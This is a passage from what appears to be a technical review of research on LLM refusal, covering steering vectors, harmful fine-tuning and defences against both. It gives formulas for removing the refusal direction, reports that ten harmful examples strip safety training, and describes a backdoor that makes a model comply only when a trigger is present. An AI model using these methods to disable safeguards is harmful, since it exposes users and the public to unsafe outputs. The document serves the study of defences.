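Zhou and colleagues suggest that the defender has an advantage, because finding their defensive text takes about an eighth of the computation needed to find a GCG suffix. They attribute this to the model's existing tendency to refuse. A simpler explanation is that they tested 64 candidates at each of 500 steps, while Zou and colleagues tested 512, eight times as many, over the same number of steps. To show that defence is easier, Zhou and colleagues would have to show that an attack search fails with 64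 candidates per step.

The provider's firmer advantages come from controlling the system around the model. It can use real role markers, which application providers normally filter out of users' text, and it can insert vectors that match no token, so nobody can type them. These advantages last only while the provider runs the model, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the defensive prefix.

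## Steering vectors: adding and removing refusal inside the model

Whoever runs a model can change its activations as well as its prompt by adding a direction called a steering vector. Adding the best-studied steering vector makes a model refuse, and removing it suppresses refusal.

### Finding the refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Their method is called difference-in-means. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations just before the reply began. For a given layer and token position, let μ be the average activation on the harmful instructions and ν the average on the harmless ones. The candidate direction is

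r = μ − ν

and r̂ = r/‖r‖ is the same direction with length 1. Every combination of layer and position gives its own candidate. The researchers tried them all on 64 further instructions and kept the one that best suppressed refusal when removed and caused it when added, with little effect on anything else.

The two operations on an activation x are:

- adding: x′ = x + r
- removing: x′ = x − (r̂·x)r̂

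The vector r is added at every token, but only at the layer it came from. Directional ablation removes the refusal direction at every layer and every token. It subtracts (r̂·x)r̂ from x, where r̂·x is the component of x along the refusal direction. This sets that component to zero and leaves everything at right angles to the direction unchanged.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the averages are μ = (4, 5) and ν = (1, 1). Then r = (3, 4), which has length 5, and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8).

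| | Activation | Component along r̂ |
|---|---|---|
| Average harmful instruction | (4, 5) | 6.4 |
| Average harmless instruction | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| A harmless request | (2, 0) | 1.2 |
| The same request after adding r | (5, 4) | 6.2 |
| A harmful request | (5, 5) | 7.0 |
| The same request after removal | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |

After the addition, the harmless request has nearly the same component as an average harmful one, so the later layers process it much like a harmful request. The removal sets the harmful request's component to zero, which is below the harmless average of 1.4. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) found in small early trials that setting the component to zero damaged performance, so they set it to the harmless average instead. In the example, that would give (1.64, 0.52).

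### The test in both directions

Without intervention, the 13 models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions and answered most of 100 harmless ones. Removing the direction made them refuse fewer of the harmful instructions and give unsafe answers, while adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

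Someone who holds the weights can also edit them once to remove refusal, with the same effect. Arditi and colleagues tested models edited this way on HarmBench. Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests without its default system prompt but only 22.6% with it, so the system prompt could still restore much of the refusal. Qwen 7B's system prompt did not have this effect (74.8% without, 79.2% with). However, whoever holds the weights can leave out the system prompt, just as they can leave out a defensive prefix.

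The direction counts as a shared mechanism only if adding it also stops attacks, which a refusal to discuss yoga doesn't show. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AlphaSteer* by running seven published jailbreaks on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. On average, the models blocked 48%, 21% and 25% of the attacks, respectively. With a refusal vector added on every prompt, all three blocked more than 99%. Adding the vector shifts every activation by the same amount, while ablation removes whatever amount is there, so the two operations are not exact opposites. But both act on the same component, so attackers and defenders can both use it.

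### One direction or several

Earlier work claimed that a single direction controls refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested this claim on 11 sets of prompts that call for different kinds of refusal. Some sets contained harmful prompts. Others contained prompts that were incomplete, asked for something the model can't do, or treated it as a person. The researchers computed a direction for each set in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

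Adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. Gemma refused 92% to 100% of prompts that called for refusal and 93% to 100% of harmless ones. The researchers had chosen the test prompts so that it refused 50% of each before steering. Because Gemma refused nearly everything with every direction, these figures don't show whether the directions differ. However, Joad and colleagues report a similar trade-off across directions at lower strengths. The directions did change the style of the refusal. One produced reminders that the model is not human, and another produced short expressions of confusion.

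Removing the directions revealed larger differences. The table shows how many previously refused prompts the models stopped refusing.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From general safety refusals | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Most effective of the 11 | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| From a mixture of all 11 sets | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The safety direction in the first row is closest to the one Arditi and colleagues found, yet removing it had little effect on this varied pool. Elsewhere in the paper, Joad and colleagues say that removing it made safety refusals collapse. That is hard to reconcile with these figures unless the different test prompts explain it.

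The mixture is a single direction, and removing it suppressed most refusals in all three models. This supports the idea that many kinds of refusal share a large component, but counts against the idea that any collection of harmful prompts will reveal *the* refusal direction. The researchers reached a similar view by breaking the activations down into simpler learned features, some of which were active across many types of refusal while others belonged to one topic or style.

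### Whether other jailbreaks suppress the same component

If prompt-based jailbreaks also work by lowering this component, quite different attacks would succeed for the same reason and might share a remedy. Yu and colleagues tested for this in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, using GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and hand-written jailbreaks. For each successful attack, they subtracted the activation on the plain request from the activation on the jailbroken version. In all three models and for all four attacks, the average change pointed away from refusal far more than chance would predict.

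They then let the attacks run but reset the refusal component to its average on plain harmful requests, and the attacks lost most of their effect. This test is not decisive, because raising the refusal component makes models refuse even harmless requests, so it could also stop an attack that worked in some other way. The measured change in the activations is better evidence, but it is also ambiguous. The refusal direction comes from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so it may partly represent how harmful a request seems. A jailbreak that disguises a request as innocent would then move the activations the same way as one that interferes with refusal itself.

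Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured activations drifting from the harmful side towards the harmless side under many-shot prompts, which fits the same pattern. Yu and colleagues tested four attacks, none of which was many-shot.

### Training a model to refuse without it

Yu and colleagues turned the attack into a training method, which they call refusal feature adversarial training. On a random share p of the harmful training requests, they remove the refusal component while the model is processing the request and train it to refuse anyway. They leave the other harmful requests and all the harmless ones alone. The loss, averaged over the training data, is

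L = −p·log P(refusal | harmful request, component removed) − (1 − p)·log P(refusal | harmful request) − log P(helpful answer | harmless request)

The direction moves as the weights change, so the program recomputes it every four training steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. It removes the direction only during training. This is meant to teach the model to recognise harmful requests from other evidence as well, so that losing one component no longer disables refusal.

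Latent adversarial training makes no assumption about which component an attacker would target. For each harmful request, a gradient search finds a limited change δ to the activations H(x) that makes a harmful reply as likely as possible, and training then adjusts the weights θ to make the model refuse despite it:

min over θ of L_refuse(H(x) + δ*), where δ* = argmin over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L_comply(H(x) + δ)

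By Yu and colleagues' count, the search takes 11 forward and 11 backward passes through the model per training step, compared with 1.5 and 1 for their own method. They argue that removing refusal is close to the worst change such a search could find. Their evidence is a comparison with 99 random directions, which is a weak test because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is unlikely to have much effect on refusal.

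The table gives attack success rates averaged over three judges. Ordinary refusal training used the same data without removing anything.

| Model and training | Refusal removed | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 53.3% | 27.1% | 29.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary refusal training | 50.8% | 28.3% | 29.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, latent adversarial training | 45.0% | 9.1% | 20.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, refusal feature training | 10.4% | 13.3% | 11.5% |
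| Mistral 7B, original | 85.6% | 63.5% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B, refusal feature training | 21.1% | 16.6% | 21.8% |
| Gemma 7B, original | 92.8% | 61.4% | 38.4% |
| Gemma 7B, refusal feature training | 18.8% | 11.6% | 8.8% |

The first column covers the attack that the new method simulates in training, so a large improvement there is expected. The other two columns matter more because training included neither GCG nor PAIR. Ordinary refusal training barely helped Llama against either attack, which suggests that the benefit came from removing the component rather than from the extra examples of refusal.

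Latent adversarial training did better against GCG and worse against PAIR. The comparison is rough because Yu and colleagues tested a single model that another team had trained and released.

The side effects on Llama were small. Its MMLU score fell from 65.9 to 65.2, and it answered 97.6% of XSTest's harmless requests, up from 97.2%. The training data included 150 other XSTest examples, so the XSTest result may make the method look better than it is. Some GCG suffixes still worked, often by getting the model to switch to another language or to slang. The researchers had computed the direction from standard English instructions, and they suggest using more varied ones.

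#### Varying how refusals begin

A developer might also make refusal harder to remove in the first place. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces the single direction to a habit in the training data: most example refusals start with the same few words. At the last layer, the gradient for the first token of refusal i is

gᵢ = Wpᵢ − w(rᵢ)

Here W is the matrix that holds one output vector for each token in the vocabulary, pᵢ is the model's current probabilities, and w(rᵢ) is the vector for the token that should open the refusal. If every refusal opens with "I", every gradient contains the same term, −w("I"), so training pushes all the activations in roughly the same direction.

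Labunets measures the spread of these updates by their stable rank, which is 1 when they all lie along one line and higher when they spread over several directions. For the opening tokens alone, the stable rank is one divided by the share of the most common opening, so it is 16 for sixteen equally common openings and 1 for a single opening.

To test the idea, Labunets fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B to refuse 40 chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings. Labunets stopped training each version once it refused at least 60% of the time. With more varied openings, refusal spread over more directions, and removing a single direction eliminated fewer refusals.

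The experiment used one very small model trained to refuse harmless questions, and the attack removed only one direction. An attacker could remove several, or compute a better one from varied refusals, much as Joad and colleagues did with their mixture. Labunets doubts that varied wording would be a complete defence. However, it requires few resources, and a developer could combine it with adversarial training.

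### Steering as a live defence

A provider could skip the retraining and add the refusal vector while the model serves users. Sheng and colleagues blocked an average of 99% of jailbreaks this way, but the model refused too many harmless requests for ordinary use. The table gives the average share of jailbreaks blocked, followed by the share of harmless XSTest requests answered.

| Model | No steering | Vector added to every prompt | AlphaSteer |
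|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% / 92.4% | 100% / 4.0% | 91.9% / 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.6% / 97.2% | 100% / 71.6% | 97.3% / 95.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24.7% / 82.0% | 99.4% / 6.0% | 98.2% / 79.2% |

With the vector added to everything, Llama answered one harmless request in 25. Qwen still answered most harmless requests, but its score on school mathematics problems fell from 96% to 1%.

AlphaSteer replaces the fixed vector with one that depends on the activation h:

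h′ = h + λΔh

λ sets the strength, and Δ is a matrix that has to meet two conditions. It should turn the activations of harmless prompts into zero, so that nothing changes, and it should turn those of harmful prompts into the refusal direction r. Suppose that harmless activations all lie on the horizontal axis, like (5, 0), and that harmful ones have a second number near 2, like (3, 2). A matrix that ignores the first number and multiplies r by half the second gives zero for (5, 0) and exactly r for (3, 2).

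The null space of harmless activations is the set of directions they never use. In practice, harmless activations vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so Sheng and colleagues treat the directions with the least variation as the null space. They then use regression to fit Δ to harmful prompts within those directions. Because this null space is approximate, a harmless prompt still gets a small push towards refusal. They also point out that aiming the same regression at the opposite of r would turn AlphaSteer into an attack.

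Its results in the table are good, but XSTest may not contain the harmless prompts that are most at risk. In *PatchBench* (October 2026), Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues looked for damage close to the attacks themselves. For each model, they collected 50 requests that it had answered harmfully. A language model then wrote 19 harmful variants and ten harmless neighbours of each request. Five neighbours kept the structure of the request but changed its purpose, and five used its alarming words in an innocent question.

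The researchers tested four methods. The first adds the refusal vector for every prompt, while conditional steering adds it only when the activations resemble those of harmful prompts. AdaSteer adjusts the vector's strength according to a measure of harmfulness. The fourth method is AlphaSteer. Each cell gives the share of harmful prompts the model refused, followed by the share of similar harmless prompts it did not refuse.

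| Method | Qwen2.5 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40.1 / 98.6 | 32.2 / 99.2 | 31.2 / 97.1 | 18.2 / 98.8 |
| Added to everything | 95.6 / 66.8 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 |
| Conditional | 82.5 / 82.4 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 58.5 / 76.8 |
| AdaSteer | 87.9 / 84.4 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 87.6 / 86.7 |
| AlphaSteer | 92.5 / 94.2 | 73.2 / 95.8 | 87.7 / 73.8 | 65.8 / 94.8 |

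On Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaSteer preserved answers to 91.2% of XSTest's harmless requests but to only 73.8% of these neighbours. Most of the loss came from neighbours that copied the structure of a harmful request, and relatively little from those that reused its words. A likely reason is that the null space protects prompts similar to the harmless ones used to estimate it, and a harmless question structured like a jailbreak is not similar enough.

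General ability tests can miss this damage. Conditional steering lowered Llama's MMLU score by 0.07 points, while its answers to harmless neighbours fell by 26 points. General ability tests can also reveal damage that other tests miss. AlphaSteer lowered the MMLU scores of Mistral and Gemma by about 10 points each, although Sheng and colleagues had found almost no loss on their own tests. Tuning probably matters a great deal. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, conditional steering scored zero on mathematics with all three models, apparently because it misclassified the problems as harmful requests. When Canesse and colleagues tuned each method on separate data, conditional steering never lowered MMLU scores by more than 3.5 points.

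A provider choosing among these methods would have to test them on its own model with harmless requests that resemble the attacks it expects. Sheng and colleagues did not establish whether AlphaSteer works on reasoning models, which now include most flagship commercial models.

### Useful vectors that weaken refusal

Steering vectors that developers use for purposes unrelated to safety can also make a model easier to attack. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) built two such vectors from harmless data for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The first was meant to make a model more willing to help, and it cut Gemma 7B's refusals of harmless prompts from 18% to 1%. The second made models more likely to answer in JSON, a structured format that software can read. Both also made jailbreaks more effective, with success rates of almost 99% in some cases.

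The result for the first vector is unsurprising, because that vector is a refusal vector with the sign reversed. A formatting vector has no obvious link to refusal. Xiong and colleagues found that steering had its largest effect on the first few tokens, making the reply less likely to open with a refusal.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, audited vectors for a wider range of traits on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They built each vector by subtracting the average activation on answers that lack a trait from the average on answers that show it. In their headline result, a self-awareness vector raised Qwen2.5 14B's rate of harmful answers from 4% to 42% without a jailbreak, and to 80% with a simple one.

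The 42% looks like an extreme case, since the same paper reports that shifts without a jailbreak are typically below 15 percentage points. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026), a later paper by two of the same researchers, found an average rise of 5.2 points on the same model across three vectors, one of them for self-awareness. Even if the other two vectors had no effect, the self-awareness vector's rise would have been about 16 points. The two papers used different judges, which may explain part of the gap. Both found much larger effects when the prompt included a jailbreak.

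Some vectors, including one for coordinating with other AI systems and one for opposing LGBTQ rights, lowered attack success. The second also made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests. A vector's subject is evidently a poor guide to its effect on safety, and its angle to the refusal direction is a much better one. Li and colleagues compared how quickly attack success rose with each vector's strength to the vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction. Under one simple jailbreak, the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95 in the five models with at least 7 billion parameters. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, showed no relationship.

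The effect also seemed to grow with model size. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, a 0.1 lower cosine similarity was associated with about 19 more points of attack success per unit of steering strength, compared with about 13 in the 7-billion-parameter version. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive. But cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, and a longer vector has a bigger effect at the same nominal strength. Li and Kasneci halved the strength when training their repair on the 14-billion-parameter model because its activations were larger, so part of the trend may reflect larger activations rather than greater sensitivity.

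### Removing the unsafe part of a vector

If the overlap with refusal does the damage, removing it from the vector v before use should repair it:

v′ = v − (r̂·v)r̂

This is directional ablation applied to the steering vector instead of the model's activations. Li and colleagues found that it reduced the average change in attack success by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. For Qwen2.5 14B under the same simple jailbreak, the change shrank from 20.6 to 17.4 points.

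Overlap with the refusal direction predicts the damage very well, but removing it repairs little, so the overlap is more useful as a warning sign than as a target for repair. The researchers propose that refusal may involve further directions that the vector still affects, as the work on several kinds of refusal would suggest, or that later layers may rebuild the missing component from what remains.

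In August 2026, Li and Kasneci reported a better repair, which learns the direction to remove. Their program searches for a unit vector b whose removal from v restores the model's refusals, subject to two limits. The vector must keep most of its intended effect, and the model must not refuse more harmless prompts than it did before steering. The search minimises

L_safety + λₑ(L_effect − εₑ) + λ_f(L_over-refusal − ε_f)

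Each ε is the tolerance for one limit. Each limit's weight λ rises while the limit is broken and falls while the limit is met, so nobody has to choose the weights by hand. The table shows average attack success over three vectors and seven conditions, six with a jailbreak and one without.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
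| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the standard refusal direction undid 13%, 45% and 15% of the increase in the three models. Removing the learned direction undid nearly all of the increase in Llama and took both Qwen models below their original rates. The search had not used three of the jailbreaks, including GCG and PAIR. The vectors kept 88% to 113% of their intended effect on average. On XSTest, over-refusal rose by at most about four points compared with the original vector. Without either limit, the search produced a vector that raised over-refusal in Llama by 50 points.

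Li and Kasneci interpret this as proof that a steering vector contains a harmful part that can be separated from the useful part. But the drop below the original rates suggests that removing the direction may also have added refusal. For example, suppose that v = (1, 0) has no refusal component and that refusal points along (0, 1). Removing b = (0.5, −0.87) from v leaves (0.75, 0.43), which pushes towards refusal. The loss rewards any increase in refusals of harmful prompts, even beyond the original level, so the search can favour directions like this. The distinction may not matter to a developer who wants a safe vector, but it does matter for the claim that the vector's harm is in one removable component.

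Steering vectors are small files that people can share, so an attacker could publish one that does its advertised job and also weakens refusal. A cautious recipient could remove the refusal direction from the vector before using it. The attacker would then need a vector that weakens refusal without having a refusal component at the layer where the recipient adds it, but the audit suggests that this is a mild restriction. After the same removal, vectors that nobody had designed as attacks kept 75% to 89% of their effect on attack success.

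## Fine-tuning: removing, restoring and protecting safety training

A steering vector has no effect once the operator stops adding it, but fine-tuning changes the weights, and the change persists in every later conversation. Safety training is itself partly fine-tuning. For a request x and a target reply y, the training program adjusts the weights θ to lower

L(θ) = −log p(y | x; θ)

The same procedure makes the model more likely to refuse if y is a refusal and more likely to comply if y is a harmful answer. The formula has no term that preserves what the model learned earlier.

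### Losing refusal, on purpose or by accident

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, undid refusal in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B chat by fine-tuning them on a few harmful requests with compliant replies. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. They then tested both models on 330 other harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the replies from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of replies with the worst score.

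| Harmful training examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

Ten examples removed safety behaviour that the developers of both models had used thousands or millions of examples to install. Training GPT-3.5 on ten examples cost less than $0.20.

Harmless data also weakened refusal. After one pass through Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, the rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama. (GPT-3.5's starting rate is higher than in the table because the system prompt was different.) The researchers suggest that the model may forget its safety training, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to refuse. In either case, a provider can't solve the problem by screening customers' data for harmful content, because data like this contains none.

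Mixing refusals into the training data helped only partly. Adding 100 refusals to the 100 harmful examples reduced GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. Adding 1,000 to Alpaca reduced it from 31.8% to 22.1%, still four times the rate before fine-tuning.

### Why a few steps are enough

A later paper with the same lead author offers an explanation. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. The probability of a harmful reply h is a product:

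p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Training can make a whole reply rare by making its first token rare, even if the rest of the reply is still almost certain to follow once that token appears. Anything that restores the first token's probability then restores the probability of the whole reply.

To test this, the researchers compared models with and without safety training, token by token, on the same harmful replies. The models differed mostly at the start of the replies. The researchers also made models without safety training begin their replies with stock refusals. One of these, the base Llama 2 7B, answered 68.6% of harmful requests harmfully when it could begin freely, but only 2.1% to 16.4% when it had to begin with a refusal, depending on the wording. A model can therefore look safe after learning little more than how to begin a refusal.

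The usual training methods do little to correct this. People who write sample replies don't write ones that start to help with a crime and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a model that almost always opens with a refusal is almost never penalised for what it would write after a harmful opening.

Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B chat on 100 harmful examples changed the model most on the first few tokens, because the loss and its gradient were largest there. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

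"Shallow" describes the model's behaviour, but its activations still contain information about harm deep into a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of replies, and reports that the activations at those tokens separated harmful from harmless replies more clearly the longer the reply had run. Ordinary safety training doesn't teach the model to stop in response to this information.

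### Training the later tokens, protecting the first

Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B chat to try to make it refuse even after it had begun a harmful reply. They used 256 examples in which a harmful reply breaks off and turns into a refusal, mixed with harmless instructions to preserve usefulness. When an attacker supplied the first 5 to 40 tokens of a harmful reply, the original model went on to produce harmful content 42% to 57% of the time, and the retrained model 3% to 5% of the time. The success rate of GCG's adversarial suffixes fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of requests. Harmful fine-tuning still worked on the retrained model, although less well in several cases.

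How far into a reply safety training takes effect also depends on the order of training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared training in stages with ordinary training on pairs of better and worse replies. Staged training suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100 of the reply, averaged over three models.

The other remedy protects the opening tokens while a customer's data is changing the model. Ordinary fine-tuning counts every token of the target reply equally. Qi and colleagues multiply the gradient at position t by

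wₜ = 2σ(βₜΔₜ), where Δₜ = log p_original(yₜ) − log p_new(yₜ)

and σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At the start the two models are identical, so Δₜ is 0 and the weight is 1. As the new model gives the target token more probability than the original did, the weight falls, and it falls faster when βₜ is large. Suppose the token has become ten times likelier. With β at 2, the value used for the second to fifth tokens, the weight is about 0.02 and learning there has nearly stopped. With β at 0.1, the value for every token after the fifth, it is still 0.89.

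The table shows the results on Llama 2 7B chat. Each task has its own score.

| Fine-tuning data | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, constrained | Task score, ordinary | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

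This is a strong result for a provider that sells fine-tuning, since the provider chooses the loss. It does not protect open-weight models, because an attacker who runs the training will use the ordinary loss.

### One example to restore refusal

A provider can also try to restore safety training after fine-tuning has damaged it. In *Safety at One Shot* (January 2026), Zhang, He and colleagues fine-tuned damaged models on a single further example, repeated ten times, which a selection procedure had picked from 256 candidates. The example is a short refusal to explain how to bypass security checks, much like the refusal that SafeEnd adds to a prompt.

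| Attack success | Original model | After 100 harmful examples | After one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

"Restored" here means returned roughly to each model's original level of safety, so Mistral still complied with one harmful request in six. Zhang and colleagues claim that the repair works regardless of how many harmful examples came before it, and the result held in their tests of up to 1,000. They also tested GPT-4.1, but OpenAI's service required at least ten examples. The damage in that test came from fine-tuning on database queries, which had raised attack success only to 12.4%, and ten refusals brought it back to zero.

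The repair lowered scores on the customer's task by at most 0.3 points in the three open models above, and Llama 2's MMLU score went from 45.78 to 45.76. Adding more refusals improved safety little and lowered task scores. On Llama 2, general refusals left attack success at 0.3% or less, while refusals about particular topics left it between 0.6% and 16.4%. None of these scores measures over-refusal, the side effect one would most expect from training on a refusal ten times.

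#### Why one might be enough

Zhang and colleagues explain the result by the shape of the gradient. For each weight matrix, they split the gradient G from one refusal into simple components of decreasing size:

G = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The 20 largest components accounted for 86% to 95% of the total σ² in the four open models. The directions overlapped with those of the average gradient over all 256 refusals by 0.75 to 0.94, where 1 is complete overlap. The researchers conclude that all refusals push the weights in the same few directions, nearly opposite to those of harmful examples, so one refusal has much the same effect as many.

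The first of these measurements is weaker evidence than it looks. Each token in a training example adds one simple component to a matrix's gradient, so any short example will have a concentrated gradient, whatever its topic. The overlap with other refusals is more informative, although the single example came from the same collection as they did. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the number of training steps needn't grow with the number of weights, but their proof assumes that the loss curves strongly in only a few directions, which the gradient measurements don't establish.

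#### Who trains last

In this experiment the customer uploads data, and the provider fine-tunes the model and then applies the repair. The customer has no access to the weights, so the provider always trains last. This order seems to matter a great deal. In the 2023 experiments, GPT-3.5 still answered 23.0% of harmful requests after training on 100 harmful examples mixed with 100 refusals, whereas here one refusal after 100 harmful examples reset a model. The models and judges differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

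When a model's weights are open, an attacker can fine-tune it after any repair. Zhang and colleagues did not attack their repaired models again, but there is little reason to think the repair would survive. If training on safe and harmful examples changes the model in opposite ways along the same few directions, the last round of training decides the outcome, and six updates were enough to remove refusal from Llama 2 the first time. The result does suggest that harmful fine-tuning suppresses refusal rather than erasing it, so a developer who has accidentally damaged an open model may be able to restore its refusals.

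### A backdoor for the provider

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model learns to show only when its input contains a particular trigger. In 2023, Qi and colleagues used fine-tuning to add one to GPT-3.5. The model then gave the worst-rated replies to 4.2% of harmful requests without the trigger and 63.3% of those with it. Such a model would pass a safety check run by anyone who didn't know the trigger.

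*Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a backdoor as a defence, with the provider holding the trigger and refusal as the hidden behaviour. When a customer uploads fine-tuning data, the provider adds 11 examples of refused harmful requests, each with a secret string of 150 random tokens in front of the system prompt. The model learns to associate the string with refusing harmful requests, and the provider then puts the same string before every conversation with that model. The string is random because a customer who guessed it could include it in harmful training examples and break the association.

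The customer's data in this test consisted of 100 harmful examples. The judge counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success.

| Attack success | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| Harmful fine-tuning, no defence | 94.9% | 75.6% |
| 11 refusals added, no secret string | 34.9% | 60.0% |
| 11 refusals added, with secret string | 3.6% | 14.9% |

Wang and colleagues also checked that the learned association was responsible for the protection. Leaving the string out of the finished Llama model's prompt raised attack success from 3.6% to 26.2%. Adding the string to a model that had trained on ordinary refusals lowered attack success only from 34.9% to 33.1%. The defended model kept about as much general ability as an undefended one, but Zhang and colleagues, who were promoting their own method, found that the backdoor defence did more harm to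 the customer's task, cutting Llama 2's score on database queries from 99.4 to 91.5.

This is one of the clearer examples of a shared mechanism, because the attack and the defence use the same training procedure and differ only in the behaviour that the trigger produces. The defence needs a provider that controls both the fine-tuning and the prompt, since someone with the weights can leave the trigger string out of the prompt and fine-tune the model again.

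### Building resistance into open weights

The developer of an open model gets no later chance to intervene, so any resistance has to be in the weights at release. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to put it there by simulating the attack during training. Their method, TAR, looks for weights that minimise

λ₁ · average of L_safety(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · L_ability(θ)

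At each step, the program fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps as an attacker would, measures how unsafe the copy has become, and uses that to adjust the original. Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the attacked copy would take a lot of computation, so the program applies the copy's gradient directly to the original. The second term keeps the model useful. Without it, the program could protect against the attack by filling the weights with noise, which would also destroy the model's useful abilities.

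TAR worked much better for removing knowledge than for protecting refusal. On multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, where guessing scores 25%, Llama 3 8B scored 70.5% with no defence. Across up to 26 different fine-tuning attacks, the TAR version averaged 35.2%, compared with 61.3% for the best earlier method. However, TAR lowered the score on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%. For refusal, it gave a small gain in protection for a large loss of usefulness. After attacks, the average jailbreak success rate was 63.9% for the TAR version and 72.5% for the ordinary model, while TAR reduced the MT-Bench score from 8.1 to 6.3. Tamirisa and colleagues also found that TAR was sometimes weak against attacks that train only a small add-on to the model.

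#### How long it lasts

A 2025 review by Stephen Casper and colleagues (cited in *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that papers on these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. The best defences had lasted only several hundred steps when outside teams tested them.

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters. They used nine kinds of tampering and searched over 40 settings for each, as a serious attacker might. They discarded any attack that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than a tenth, because an attacker also needs a model that works. Their judge scored replies from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly they complied. Every model scored at least 0.74 under the most effective attack on it, and a preliminary check of two larger models found similar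 results.

The 21 models included five defended versions of Llama 3 8B. One had gone through Yu and colleagues' refusal feature training, which had done well against GCG and PAIR but offered no clear protection here. TAR lowered the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76, but the TAR model scored only 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model, so it may seem safer partly because it is less capable. Most of the drop in its MMLU-Pro score came from wrong answers, and the rest came from failing to follow the answer format.

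Hossain and colleagues then tuned two defences against a much weaker attack, limited to 64 steps and data that was 2% harmful. One of them, Booster, cut the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3 8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama 3 8B. Against the full attack, no setting of either defence brought the score below 0.82. Defences like these might therefore help a provider whose customers upload mostly harmless data, but they don't stop a determined person who has the weights. The tests covered only defences meant to preserve refusal, so they don't overturn TAR's better results on removing knowledge.

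### Supplying the bad behaviour so that the model needn't learn it

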